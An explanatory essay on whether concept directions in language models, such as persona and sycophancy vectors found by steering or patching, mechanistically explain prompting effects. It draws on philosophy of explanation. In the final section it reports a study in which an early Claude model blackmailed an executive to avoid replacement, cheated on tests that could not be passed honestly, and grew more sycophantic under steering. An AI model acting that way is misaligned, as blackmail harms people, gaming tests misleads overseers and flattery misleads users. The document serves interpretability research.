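# What would count as a mechanistic explanation of a prompting effect in a language model

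## Prompting effects and how researchers look for their causes

A prompting effect is a difference in a language model's behaviour that comes from a difference in its prompt, while the model's weights stay the same. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, set during training. The prompt is the text the model receives before it starts to write. A user who adds "answer briefly" to a request is using a prompting effect. Companies that deploy language models use prompting effects on a larger scale by placing long instructions before every conversation.

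Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour, try to explain these effects. They often start by finding a direction in the space of the model's internal states that is associated with a concept such as agreeableness or fear. They then show that a prompt shifts the internal states along that direction, and offer the shift as the reason the behaviour changed. The dispute over whether the shift explains the behaviour or only redescribes it is partly about experiments and partly about what an explanation is.

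### One false belief, two instructions

Suppose a user writes that 18 − 12 is 5 and asks for the model's own view. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) uses this subtraction as an example and classes the reply "6" as correct disagreement. Suppose also that the user's message comes after either an agreeing prompt (an instruction to go along with what users believe) or a correcting prompt (an instruction to correct their mistakes). The model answers 5 under the agreeing prompt and 6 under the correcting prompt.

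The answer 5 is a case of factual sycophancy, which Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, describe as a model's deference to a user's false beliefs. Real cases are usually less tidy than this example, because an instruction changes only how likely an answer is. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) found that adding an instruction against sycophancy, while keeping the user's wrong belief fixed, raised the share of correct answers from the Chinese model Qwen by at most 7.2 percentage points. Opposed instructions can have a much larger effect. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, gave a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, paired instructions for and against sycophancy. A second language model rated the answers at about 81 out of 100 for sycophancy under the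 instruction for it and about 23 under the instruction against it.

An explanation must account for the contrast between the two runs, in which the model answers 5 under the agreeing prompt and 6 under the correcting one. Much of what happens inside the model is common to both runs, including the processing of the digits and the question. Those steps help cause both answers, so they cannot explain why the answers differ. A different contrast would call for a different cause. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) defines sycophancy as a change of answer caused by the user's stating a belief, so it compares a question that includes the user's opinion with the same question after neutralising the opinion. In the sum example, both prompts contain the opinion, and only the instruction differs.

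### How an instruction reaches the answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). The list at a given layer and token position is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and uses these scores to pick one.

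Most current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer does its work by addition. If h(ℓ) stands for the activations after layer ℓ, then

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

where "attention" and "MLP" (multi-layer perceptron) are the outputs of the layer's two parts. The running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. What one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them removes it. Something added at layer 10 can therefore affect the computation at layer 25 directly.

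Attention is the only operation in a standard transformer that moves information from one token position to another, as *Sightline* (2026) points out. The MLP processes each position separately. Each attention layer contains several heads, and a head updates a position by assigning weights to that position and the earlier ones, taking a weighted sum of information from them, and adding the result to the residual stream. Hybrid models replace some attention layers with state-space layers, which also move information between positions.

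In the sum example, just before the model gives its first word of reply, the nearby text is the same in both runs, and only the earlier instruction differs. If attention carried nothing forward from the instruction, the activations at that position would be identical, and so would the scores for the next token. Some attention heads must therefore carry the difference to that position, either directly from the instruction or in stages through the tokens of the user's message. This still leaves many possible routes to search. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, calculate that in Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized open model, the prediction made at token 101 draws on 64,000 attention links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers.

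Once the model begins to reply, its own words become part of the input. If one reply opens with "You're right" and another with "Actually", the difference between their activations reflects those words as well as the instruction. To avoid this, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, take a reply that the model gave under an instruction, feed the same words to the model again without the instruction, and subtract one set of activations from the other. The difference at each token of the reply is the instruction's contribution to the activations.

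### Extracting a direction

That contribution is still a list of thousands of numbers for every layer and token, which researchers can summarise using a concept direction. They usually find one by comparing average activations on two sets of texts. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known method for character traits, the persona vector.

Heyman and Vandeputte reused the recipe, and their account of it gives the steps. For a trait such as sycophancy, an automated pipeline writes five instructions that call for the trait, five that call for its opposite, and twenty questions on which the trait might show. Pairing every instruction with every question yields 100 prompts of each kind. The model answers each prompt ten times. A judge model then scores the answers, and the researchers discard the incoherent ones and those in which the instruction failed to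 take. They average the activations over the tokens of each remaining answer, average again over all answers of the same kind, and subtract:

persona vector = average over trait answers − average over opposite answers

Each layer has one such vector. The method needs little enough data and compute that researchers can apply it widely. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports vectors for 240 traits, and *Neural Transparency* (2025) used only 400 responses per trait from a small Llama model.

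The result depends on which tokens are averaged and which layer is used. *Persona Matters* (2026) computes the averages in three ways: over all the prompt tokens, over all the response tokens, or at the last prompt token alone. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) uses layer 20 of 28 in Qwen 2.5-7B because the effects there were stable and easy to interpret. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu work with two sycophancy directions in a single model, one taken from the end of the prompt at layer 15 and one from the responses at layer 20, so it is a simplification to speak of "the" sycophancy direction.

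The recipe also needs a working prompting effect to start from. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, could not extract an "evil" vector from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b in the standard way. The model refused to produce evil answers when the word appeared in its instructions, which left one of the two sets of answers empty. When the recipe does work, part of the result is guaranteed by algebra. Averaged over the answers used to compute the vector, the trait answers must lie further along it than the opposite answers do, by exactly the vector's length. Sycophantic instructions will therefore always push activations along the sycophancy direction, on average, for the original questions. Testing whether they do so more generally requires new questions or new instructions, where the claim could turn out false.

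### Reading and changing a coordinate

Let v be a direction, scaled to length one, and h an activation. The coordinate of h along v is a single number,

z = v · h

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Reading a coordinate leaves the model alone. A run in which nobody adds or replaces anything, so that the activations result from the prompt alone, is a natural run.

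Steering adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs:

h → h + αv

The researcher chooses α, and commonly uses the same value at every token. A negative α pushes the other way.

Patching replaces part of the activations in one run with the values they had in a run on another prompt. Write hA for the activation under the agreeing prompt and hC for the one at the matching position under the correcting prompt. Patching the coordinate alone is then

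hA → hA + v(v · hC − v · hA)

which gives the agreeing run the other run's coordinate and leaves the rest as it was. One can also patch the whole activation, or the output of one attention head.

Ablation removes something. For a direction, the formula is

h → h − v(v · h)

which sets the coordinate to zero. For a component such as an attention head, ablation usually means putting zeros or an average in place of its output.

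To illustrate the differences, suppose each activation has only two numbers and v is (1, 0), so the coordinate is the first number. Suppose also that hA is (3, 2) and hC is (−1, 5).

| Change to the agreeing run's activation | Result |
|---|---|
| None (natural run) | (3, 2) |
| Steering with α = −2 | (1, 2) |
| Patching the coordinate | (−1, 2) |
| Patching the whole activation | (−1, 5) |
| Ablating the direction | (0, 2) |

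Steering with α = −4 would have matched the coordinate patch here, but the gap between the two runs varies from token to token, so a fixed α cannot match it throughout. Ablation set the coordinate to zero, a value that occurred in neither natural run. In a real model, zero may be far from anything a prompt produces, and for sycophancy Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu instead substituted the coordinate from the opposite instruction. The correcting prompt would also have changed the second number from 2 to 5, which no operation on v alone can do.

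To measure what such a change does, researchers pick a number M that summarises the behaviour. For the sum, M could be the logit for "5" minus the logit for "6". The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the effect of a patch as M in the natural run minus M in the altered run. It also gives a relative measure, illustrated with honesty and sycophancy, which divides the change in M that the patch produces by the whole difference in M between the two natural runs. A value near 1 means the patch reproduces most of the prompting effect, and a value near 0 means it has very little effect. The fraction can fall below 0 or exceed 1, and it becomes unreliable when M barely differs between the two natural runs.

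### Four questions about a coordinate

A researcher can use these tools to ask four questions about the sycophancy coordinate. Papers often conflate them, although answering yes to one does not answer the next.

Researchers can test whether the coordinate z changes with the prompt by running the model under both prompts and reading z at the same position. This requires no intervention (a change to one variable that affects the outcome only through that variable). But z can rise under the agreeing prompt without influencing the answer, just as a barometer falls before a storm without causing it.

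Steering tests whether changing the coordinate changes the behaviour. Zeng and colleagues steered two models on 53 traits, at strengths from 0 to 2.5 times the persona vector, and a judge scored each trait out of 100. They called a trait steerable if its score began below 70 and steering raised it by at least 10 points. In Qwen3-8B, 16 of the 19 general character traits met that standard, and sycophancy was among the traits with the largest gains. Such a result shows that the later layers respond when researchers steer along the direction, but it doesn't show what happens without steering.

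*Does the prompt act through the coordinate?* Even if steering along v can produce the answer 5, the agreeing prompt might produce it largely by other routes, just as a fever can break without aspirin. To test this, researchers run the model on the agreeing prompt, hold the coordinate at the value it has under the correcting prompt, and measure how much of the difference between the two prompts' answers disappears. Statisticians call it mediation when a cause produces its effect through an intermediate variable.

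*How does the model compute the coordinate and use it?* Even if the whole effect passed through z, that would not show which attention heads bring the instruction's influence to the answer, how the layers before v turn the instruction into a higher coordinate, or how the layers after v turn a higher coordinate into a preference for "5". An answer would be a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections proposed as responsible for the behaviour. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu search separately for the circuits before and after the chosen layer. They caution that the components that carry the effect of steering are not necessarily the ones that produce sycophancy without steering.

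### What counts as an answer

Researchers who disagree about prompting effects largely disagree about how many of these questions an explanation must answer. Beckmann and Butlin require fairly little. They write that persona vectors "provide the mechanistic explanation" of emergent misalignment, in which a model trained further on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to give malicious answers on unrelated topics. Their reasoning is that the training moves the model along a direction, and adding or subtracting that direction switches the bad behaviour on or off. Emergent misalignment is not a prompting effect, because further training alters the weights, but the same reasoning would apply to one. Barez and colleagues are stricter about steering. They count successful steering as evidence of causal influence but say it should not, by itself, be treated as a mechanistic explanation,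 since an added vector can disturb several features at once or work through unintended pathways.

Both sides can find support in the philosophy of science. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports that philosophers distinguish mechanistic models from descriptive ones, which do not aim to capture a system's causal structure. A defender of directions can reply that these are plainly more than descriptions, because researchers can set a direction's value and the answer changes accordingly. But on the account the paper draws on, a mechanism is a set of parts and activities organised to produce the phenomenon, and a single coordinate is not an organisation of parts. A sceptic will add that researchers found the direction by averaging sycophantic answers, so saying "the model agreed because its sycophancy coordinate rose" sounds almost circular.

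Some explanations do not mention a direction. Shapira and colleagues suggest that revising answers in light of what it reads is generally useful to a model, but produces factual sycophancy when the model gives a user's assertion more weight than the evidence warrants. If that is right, knowing a direction's coordinates is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding why the agreeing prompt yields 5.

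## The view that a direction only renames the effect

A sceptic about concept directions would say that explanations citing a sycophancy coordinate merely repeat the question. Philosophers use the phrase "dormitive virtue" for such answers. It comes from Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), in which doctors examining a candidate for their profession ask why opium puts people to sleep. He answers that opium has a "dormitive virtue", whose nature is to make the senses drowsy.

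In *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle*, Elanor Taylor collects philosophers' complaints about the candidate's answer. If having a dormitive virtue just means reliably causing sleep, the answer is circular. If the virtue is something else in the opium, it is mysterious, because the only evidence for it is the sleep. Other critics object that the answer leaves out causal detail, such as how the morphine in opium binds to receptors in the brain.

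The objection that a coordinate along the direction is mysterious is weak, because a researcher can compute it before the model writes anything. The objection that the explanation is circular is more serious, because the direction is derived from sycophantic answers. A coordinate alone also leaves out the causal detail.

### Effects as things to explain

The philosopher Robert Cummins, in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*, gives the sceptic a more general argument. He rejects the idea that scientists explain an event by deducing it from a law. Laws, he argues, describe what happens but don't explain why. Balmer's formula gives the wavelengths of the light that hydrogen emits. A spectral line at a predicted wavelength confirms the formula, but nobody thinks the formula explains why the line is there.

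Psychologists call most of their laws "effects". In the McGurk effect, the consonant a speaker's mouth appears to form affects what people hear. It would be odd to cite the McGurk effect to explain why a listener misheard, since the mishearing is an instance of it. Cummins concludes that psychologists have to explain the effects themselves. Accurate prediction does not turn an effect into an explanation either. Sailors used tables to predict tides for centuries before Newton explained them, and his explanation did not improve the predictions.

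On this view, a researcher discovers two new effects by showing that agreeing prompts raise the sycophancy coordinate and that a high coordinate goes with sycophantic answers. A precise equation linking the coordinate to the probability of "5" would be a third effect, much like Balmer's formula.

Cummins's alternative is functional analysis, which breaks a capacity down into simpler capacities and shows how exercising them in an organised way amounts to exercising the whole. His examples include an assembly line and the multiplication of 27 by 32, which breaks down into multiplying and adding single digits. He considers an analysis more interesting when the parts are much less sophisticated than the whole and different in kind from it, because their organisation then explains more. A direction offers an analysis of sorts, since it divides the capacity to agree on instruction into the capacity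 to turn an instruction into a coordinate and the capacity to answer in line with that coordinate. But the second capacity is hardly simpler than the original, so the analysis is not very interesting by Cummins's measure.

### A gap that algebra guarantees

The circularity complaint rests on the guaranteed gap between the two groups of answers used to extract a direction, and the proof is short. Let μA and μB be the average activations of the sycophantic and the opposite answers, d = μA − μB their difference, and v = d/|d| the same difference scaled to length one. Reading a coordinate involves only multiplying and adding, so the average of a group's coordinates equals the coordinate of its average activation. The gap between the groups' average coordinates is therefore

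v · μA − v · μB = v · d = (d · d)/|d| = |d|

Suppose the group means are (2, 2) and (1, 0). Their difference is d = (1, 2), which has length √5. The average coordinate along d is (2 + 4)/√5 = 6/√5 for the first group and 1/√5 for the second, so the gap is 5/√5 = √5, or about 2.24.

This derivation applies to any two groups of answers. A researcher could sort the answers by coin toss, label one group sycophantic, and still find that it lay further along the "sycophancy direction" than the other.

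With thousands of dimensions, the guaranteed gap can be large enough to look like a discovery. Suppose each activation consists of 4,000 independent random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, and a coin toss splits 200 texts into two groups of 100. Each entry of d is a difference between two averages of 100 numbers, so it has a variance of 2/100, and the length of d is about √(4,000 × 0.02), or 8.9. Within each group, the coordinates along v have a standard deviation of only about 1. A chart would therefore show two clusters about nine standard deviations apart, even though the texts were grouped at random. If new texts were split by coin toss, the gap between their groups along the same v would be zero on average. Correlations between the numbers in real activations weaken the illusion, but researchers still have to guard against it.

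This problem has occurred in practice. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) extracted three directions from a model's wrong answers to medical questions, one for each kind of error. Removing these directions from the activations cut a classifier's accuracy at telling the errors apart from 51.4% to 25.8%. But when Liu extracted the directions from one half of the data and removed them from the other half, accuracy did not change significantly. One safeguard is to leave a text out when computing the direction used to score it, as Gangloff (2026) does in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*.

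Other properties of the extraction data are not fixed in advance. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) computed directions for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B, an older open model. They rescaled the coordinates so that the two group averages always fell at +1 and −1, but the spread around those averages still varied by behaviour, from two tight clusters to broad, overlapping ones. Steering had larger and more reliable effects where the clusters overlapped less. Across all 36 behaviours, steering pushed the model away from the intended answer on about a third of the test prompts, ranging from 3% to 50% for individual behaviours.

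### Information the model may not use

If a direction passes the test on new prompts, its coordinate carries information about the prompt, and a researcher can decode that information with a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. Barez and colleagues warn that later layers may never use what a probe decodes. Take the two-number activations used earlier, (3, 2) under the agreeing prompt and (−1, 5) under the correcting prompt, and suppose the later layers favor "5" over "6" by an amount equal to the first number. The second number identifies the prompt, but changing it has no effect on the answer.

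*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) found a gap of this kind in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. The prompts had one-word answers, such as "2 + 5 =" and "Paris is the capital of". For each type of prompt, Billa chose one answer and subtracted the average activation on prompts with other answers from the average on prompts with that answer. Billa then steered with this difference on the other prompts to test whether this made the chosen answer more probable. A trained probe classified the prompts with over 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering at the early layers had no effect.

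Steering worked at layers where the model's own output step could already decode the answer. Billa measured this by applying the final conversion into token scores to activations from earlier layers and counting how often the right answer scored highest. Across 24 concepts with two possible answers each, the correlation between a concept's highest rate of right answers at any layer and its largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91, depending on the model. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, steering towards a continent raised its probability by 0.77. For concepts involving odd and even numbers, the change was typically below 0.01.

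A direction can separate prompts very well and still be useless for steering. Even then, the model may use the information present at early layers. Later layers compute the answer from the output of earlier ones, and they may use that information in a form that adding a fixed vector does not reproduce.

Liu's larger study of medical errors had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer each exam question ten times. Liu labelled a wrong answer "overthinking" if it ran to more than 200 tokens and the model got the same question right in at least six of the ten attempts. A probe on the activation at the last token distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common class. Liu then tried to correct the errors with 29 versions of fixed steering on 1,273 test questions, and none reliably improved accuracy. Vectors matched to the type of error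 changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.8 to +2.4. The code itself worked, since the same procedure with a refusal direction raised refusals from 4 to as many as 9 out of 50 borderline requests.

The overthinking direction was decodable, and intervening on it also affected the model's answers. When Liu reran three of the conditions, steering changed between 38% and 56% of the answers, more of them for the worse than for the better. Removing the direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions made almost no difference on average. Liu favors the interpretation that the direction overlaps with computations the model needs for the task, but allows that the direction may itself be necessary for correct reasoning. Under either interpretation, the direction a probe uses to detect overthinking does not have the function of causing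 it. The failure was specific to adding fixed vectors, since a small trained network that adjusted each activation according to its current state improved accuracy by 2.8 points.

An experiment on a prompting effect gives better evidence for unused information. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer wrongly when judging statements true or false. They started with an existing direction for truth. They then split the activations into thousands of features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the truth direction, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 22 features appeared in the top 200 of both lists.

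Tiwari and colleagues flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers by removing features that ranked high on both lists, depending on how many they removed. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for alignment flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The gap between the first two groups was smaller when they repeated the test on five resamples of the data (10.5% against 5.9%), but it held in each. The features that ranked high only for alignment had a much larger effect on the truth coordinate itself. A truth coordinate can therefore move a lot for reasons that hardly affect the answer. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that in two smaller models, too, the features that produce a probe's score are mostly different from those that drive the text the model writes.

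A mismatch between a probe and the model's output is weaker evidence than an intervention. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a probe on Qwen 2.5 7B ranked dangerous medical cases above safe ones about 98% of the time, while the model's answers flagged only 45% of the dangerous ones. The model did not make full use of the information the probe could read, but the 45% it flagged may have depended on that information.

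### What a dispositional claim can tell us

In *Causal Explanation*, the philosopher David Lewis partly defends the appeal to a dormitive virtue. He argues that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history, and the candidate's answer gives a little. It implies that something about the opium itself is involved, which rules out, for instance, the possibility that opium is inert and merchants secretly give the patients a real sleeping drug.

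A coordinate can also provide this kind of information. If the agreeing prompt raises the sycophancy coordinate at layer 15, at the last token before the reply, then the instruction's influence does not reach that position only in later layers. Lewis does not claim that all such information is equally valuable, and a sceptic can accept his point while thinking that this particular information has little value.

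Taylor notes that philosophers object mostly to the general claim that opium causes sleep because of its dormitive virtue. They are more tolerant of a contrast, such as the claim that Laura fell asleep faster than Sarah because Laura took opium, which has a dormitive virtue, and Sarah did not. Prompting effects are contrasts of this kind. Taylor also argues that an explanation has to report a real dependence of a kind that suits the setting. Engineers who want an early warning of sycophantic answers may need only the coordinate, but researchers who claim to have found the mechanism, like pharmacologists, have to explain more.

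The most effective reply to the circularity complaint is to extract the direction from texts unrelated to the prompts being explained, as researchers have done with emotion vectors taken from stories. A positive gap is then no longer guaranteed. For example, suppose v from the earlier example, (1, 2)/√5, is applied to two new groups with means (3, 0) and (1, 1). The difference between the means is (2, −1), and its coordinate along v is (2 − 2)/√5 = 0. Other new groups could give a negative gap. If a direction from unrelated texts gives a clear positive gap between the agreeing and correcting prompts, the researchers have learned something that could have turned out false.

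The case that a direction does more than rename the effect is even stronger if the same coordinate predicts behaviour that wasn't used to find it, such as which sums the model will get wrong to please a user, or whether it will praise a bad poem. Similarly, a "dormitive virtue" would be more than a name for opium's effect if it let doctors predict the right dose and which other plants would work.

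These replies defeat the charge that the direction is empty, but they don't answer Cummins's argument. Tide tables predicted the tides without explaining how the moon causes them. A coordinate may likewise predict a wide range of sycophantic behaviour without explaining what produces it.

### Who named the direction?

A direction that influences the answer may still have an inaccurate name. Researchers usually name a direction after the trait they asked for in their instructions. But the direction is a difference between two averages, so it includes every way the two sets of texts differ on average. For example, sycophantic answers may also be warmer, shorter or more likely to begin with "yes" than the opposite answers, and the direction would include those differences too.

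Mathematical concepts are useful for testing the names given to directions because they have exact definitions. Gangloff built vectors for 201 mathematical concepts from texts that a language model wrote about them. Steering along these vectors often raised the concept's coordinate when the model reread its own output, but barely changed the content. In answers to everyday questions, such as how many seconds there are in a week, the concept's name almost never appeared, with or without steering. A judge model that compared steered and unsteered texts did not rate the steered ones as more about the concept.

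The vectors did reflect which concepts are closely related, but counts of words and word pairs in the same texts reflected this at least as well. Once Gangloff removed what the counts could account for, the vectors no longer reflected these relationships at all. The vectors also didn't show which of two concepts includes the other. The model represented more about the concepts than their vectors did, since a probe could read from its activations whether an object is an instance of a structure. A name like "the vocabulary of texts about rings" may be more accurate for these vectors than "ring".

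This doubt applies more to some concepts than to others. Gangloff also compared each concept vector with the direction that most strongly makes the model write the concept's name. Emotion vectors aligned with that direction several times more closely than vectors for mathematical concepts did, but still only slightly, with average cosines of 0.06 and 0.09 in two models (1 would mean identical directions).

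*From Stories to Features* (2026) tests for a vocabulary effect by replacing the words that most distinguish the two sets of texts, recomputing the vector and checking whether it still points the same way. As a control, it replaces randomly chosen words instead. It also shows that steering can make a model use more words linked to a concept without successfully steering it toward the concept itself. Stronger steering made Qwen3-8B use more words linked to the target concept, but across pairs of concepts the increase had a rank correlation of only 0.36 with how well the steering worked.

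Successful steering does not show that a vector is named correctly either, since many different vectors can have the same effect on behaviour, as *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. In Liu's data, about 88% of the overthinking vector (by squared length) lay along a direction common to all the kinds of error, so "wrongness" would have described most of it better.

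To justify a name for a direction, researchers need evidence from cases where rival names imply different behavior. In the subtraction example, the user could say that 18 − 12 is 6, which is true, or 5, which is false. If pushing along the direction makes the model agree more readily in both cases, it is a direction for agreement. The name "sycophancy" would fit better if the direction affected the model's answers mainly when the user was wrong, and if the effect depended on whether the claim was the user's own opinion or a line quoted from a textbook.

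### Evidence that would satisfy the sceptic

A sceptic who objects that the explanation is circular should accept a fairly modest experiment. Researchers would compute the direction in advance from texts that contain neither the instructions nor the questions they want to explain. They would then show that new agreeing and correcting prompts differ more along this direction than along directions computed the same way from shuffled labels.

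To show that the model uses the information in the coordinate, they would also have to patch its value from the correcting run into the agreeing run and find that the model's answer shifts from 5 towards 6. Equally large changes along other directions that distinguish the prompts just as well should have much less effect. Justifying the direction's name would take separate tests, such as ones that distinguish sycophancy from mere agreement.

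A follower of Cummins would count all of this as the careful discovery of an effect. To satisfy that sceptic, researchers would have to explain what raises the coordinate and what reads it, in terms simpler than the behaviour. For the subtraction, they might show, without using the word "sycophancy", that certain attention heads copy the user's "5" forward, that other components compute 6, and that the instruction changes how much weight each receives in the final scores.

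## The view that a direction explains the effect if changing it changes the behaviour

People could use Newton's theory, but not tide tables, to work out how high the water would rise if the moon were twice as far away. The philosopher Jim Woodward treats this as the main difference between describing and explaining. He argues in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997) that an explanation traces how one thing depends on others, which lets us work out what would have happened if those other things had been different. He calls the questions an explanation answers "what-if-things-had-been-different questions".

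An explanation of why the model answered 5 must therefore name something that, if it had been different, would have led the model to answer 6. The sycophancy coordinate qualifies if lowering it would have changed the answer. Woodward does not require an explanation to use terms simpler than the behaviour itself, so someone who thinks directions explain behaviour can use his account to reject Cummins's demand for such terms.

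### Interventions on a coordinate

In *Downward Causation and Levels*, Woodward says that X causes Y when some possible intervention on X would change Y in a regular way. "Regular" means that, within some range of circumstances, setting X to a particular value always leads to the same value of Y, or to the same probabilities for its values. Allowing for probabilities makes the definition fit language models, which often choose tokens at random, favouring those with higher scores.

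In Woodward's account, causes are variables, meaning quantities that can take different values. A direction is a fixed list of numbers, identical in every run, so strictly speaking only the coordinate along it, which varies from run to run, can be a cause.

Earlier philosophers defined causes by what a free human action could bring about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* argues that free action cannot be so central to the definition, and that the concept of an intervention works better. In his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*, Woodward sets four conditions on an intervention on X with respect to Y. It must change X, override whatever normally sets X, affect Y only through X, and not coincide systematically with anything that affects Y by another route. Turning a barometer's needle by hand meets all four conditions, and no storm follows, so the needle's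 position does not cause storms.

Changing the prompt alters thousands of other numbers along with the sycophancy coordinate, so it is not an intervention on that coordinate. Patching the coordinate comes much closer, because it sets the coordinate's value, z, regardless of the prompt and leaves the rest of that activation unchanged. Steering changes the value to z + α, which still depends on the prompt because z does. It can nevertheless show that the coordinate matters, provided researchers choose α without regard to the prompt.

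Both operations have trouble with the condition that X be the only route. Let w be another direction of length one, say for warmth. Steering along v also changes the coordinate along w:

w · (h + αv) = w · h + α(w · v)

If w · v is 0.4, steering along v with α = 10 raises the warmth coordinate by 4. When the model then agrees more often, the added warmth may be the cause. Researchers can check by removing the part of v that lies along w and steering with what is left.

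### How coarse a cause may be

If an activation consists of 4,000 numbers, it can vary in 3,999 independent ways without changing its coordinate along v. Woodward allows causes as coarse as this. The molecules of a gas can be arranged in countless ways at the same temperature, but once the temperature is fixed, their individual energies make almost no further difference to the pressure. He calls this conditional independence. Chemists rely on it when they explain a reaction while ignoring most of nuclear physics. Atoms would not exist without nuclear forces, but a few variables, such as the mass and charge of the nucleus, capture everything about those forces that affects how atoms combine.

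Other coarse variables have less consistent effects. Total cholesterol is the sum of two main kinds that affect the heart differently, so the effect of raising it depends on which kind a diet raises. Woodward excludes such "ambiguous" manipulations and would not count total cholesterol as a cause. The sycophancy coordinate would be ambiguous in the same way if an instruction to agree and a request for politeness both raised it to 3, but the model answered 5 in one case and 6 in the other.

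Woodward also adopts proportionality, which the philosopher Stephen Yablo illustrated with a pigeon. The pigeon has learned to peck at anything red, and it pecks at a scarlet card. Saying that it pecked because the card was scarlet would be true but too specific, since it would have pecked at a crimson card too. "Because the card was coloured" would be too broad. A proportional cause includes what makes a difference to the effect and leaves out the rest. In the subtraction example, the full list of 4,000 numbers is too specific, because many other lists would also have led to 5. "The model received an instruction" is too broad, because the correcting prompt is an instruction as well. The coordinate would be about right if the answer changed from 6 to 5 whenever the coordinate rose above a certain value.

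Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, argues that proportionality does not rescue Woodward's account, which then overshoots and recommends explanations so high-level that they are virtually vacuous. Language models offer a good example of the danger. A model computes the logit for "5" by multiplying the final activation h by a fixed list of numbers, u₅, and does the same for "6" with u₆. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the difference between the logits is

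u₅ · h − u₆ · h = (u₅ − u₆) · h

This is itself a coordinate, along the direction u₅ − u₆. It is perfectly proportional to the choice between the two answers, and patching it would transfer the whole prompting effect from one run to the other. But using it to explain the answer amounts to saying that the model answered 5 because it scored 5 higher than 6. Woodward's account partly avoids this problem because it requires cause and effect to be suitably distinct. Researchers who use his account therefore have to show that their coordinate is more than an early reading of the answer.

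### Emotion vectors in Claude

The best-known recent case for directions as causes is Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), which studied 171 emotion words in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, the researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who felt it, without using the word or its direct synonyms. They averaged the residual stream over each story from the fiftieth token onwards, then over all the stories for that emotion, and subtracted the mean across emotions. Finally, they removed the main directions along which the activations varied in emotionally neutral dialogues.

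Although the vectors came from stories, they also responded to users' prompts. In one test, a user reported taking a dose of the painkiller Tylenol, feeling great and wanting more. Raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, a change of one digit, increased the coordinate for "terrified" in the later layers, especially at the last token before the reply. The early layers showed no clear difference at the digit itself. Emotional vocabulary can't account for the increase, because the two prompts use the same words.

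Sofroniew and colleagues then steered the model. In one scenario, an AI assistant at a fictional company learns from emails that it is about to be replaced, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. They used an early version of the model, because the released version recognised the scenario as a test too often to attempt blackmail. They also gave the model programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass, and recorded how often it cheated. The table gives the results for the blackmail scenario and one of the programming tasks, with steering at 5% of the typical length of an activation.

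| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven such programming tasks, the model cheated about 5% of the time when steered strongly away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time when steered equally strongly towards it. Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, and steering away from them made it harsher. One user believed that their paintings predicted the future. The unsteered model politely explained why coincidences can look like predictions, but when steered towards "loving", it encouraged the belief.

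An experiment on preferences connects the steering to the model's behaviour in natural runs. The researchers asked the model to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and converted the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Activities that raised the "blissful" coordinate tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that raised "hostile" tended to score lower (−0.74). Steering with "blissful" while the model read an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the correlation between an emotion's coordinate and the scores in natural runs predicted the effect of steering with that emotion (r = 0.85), which would be surprising if the two were unrelated.

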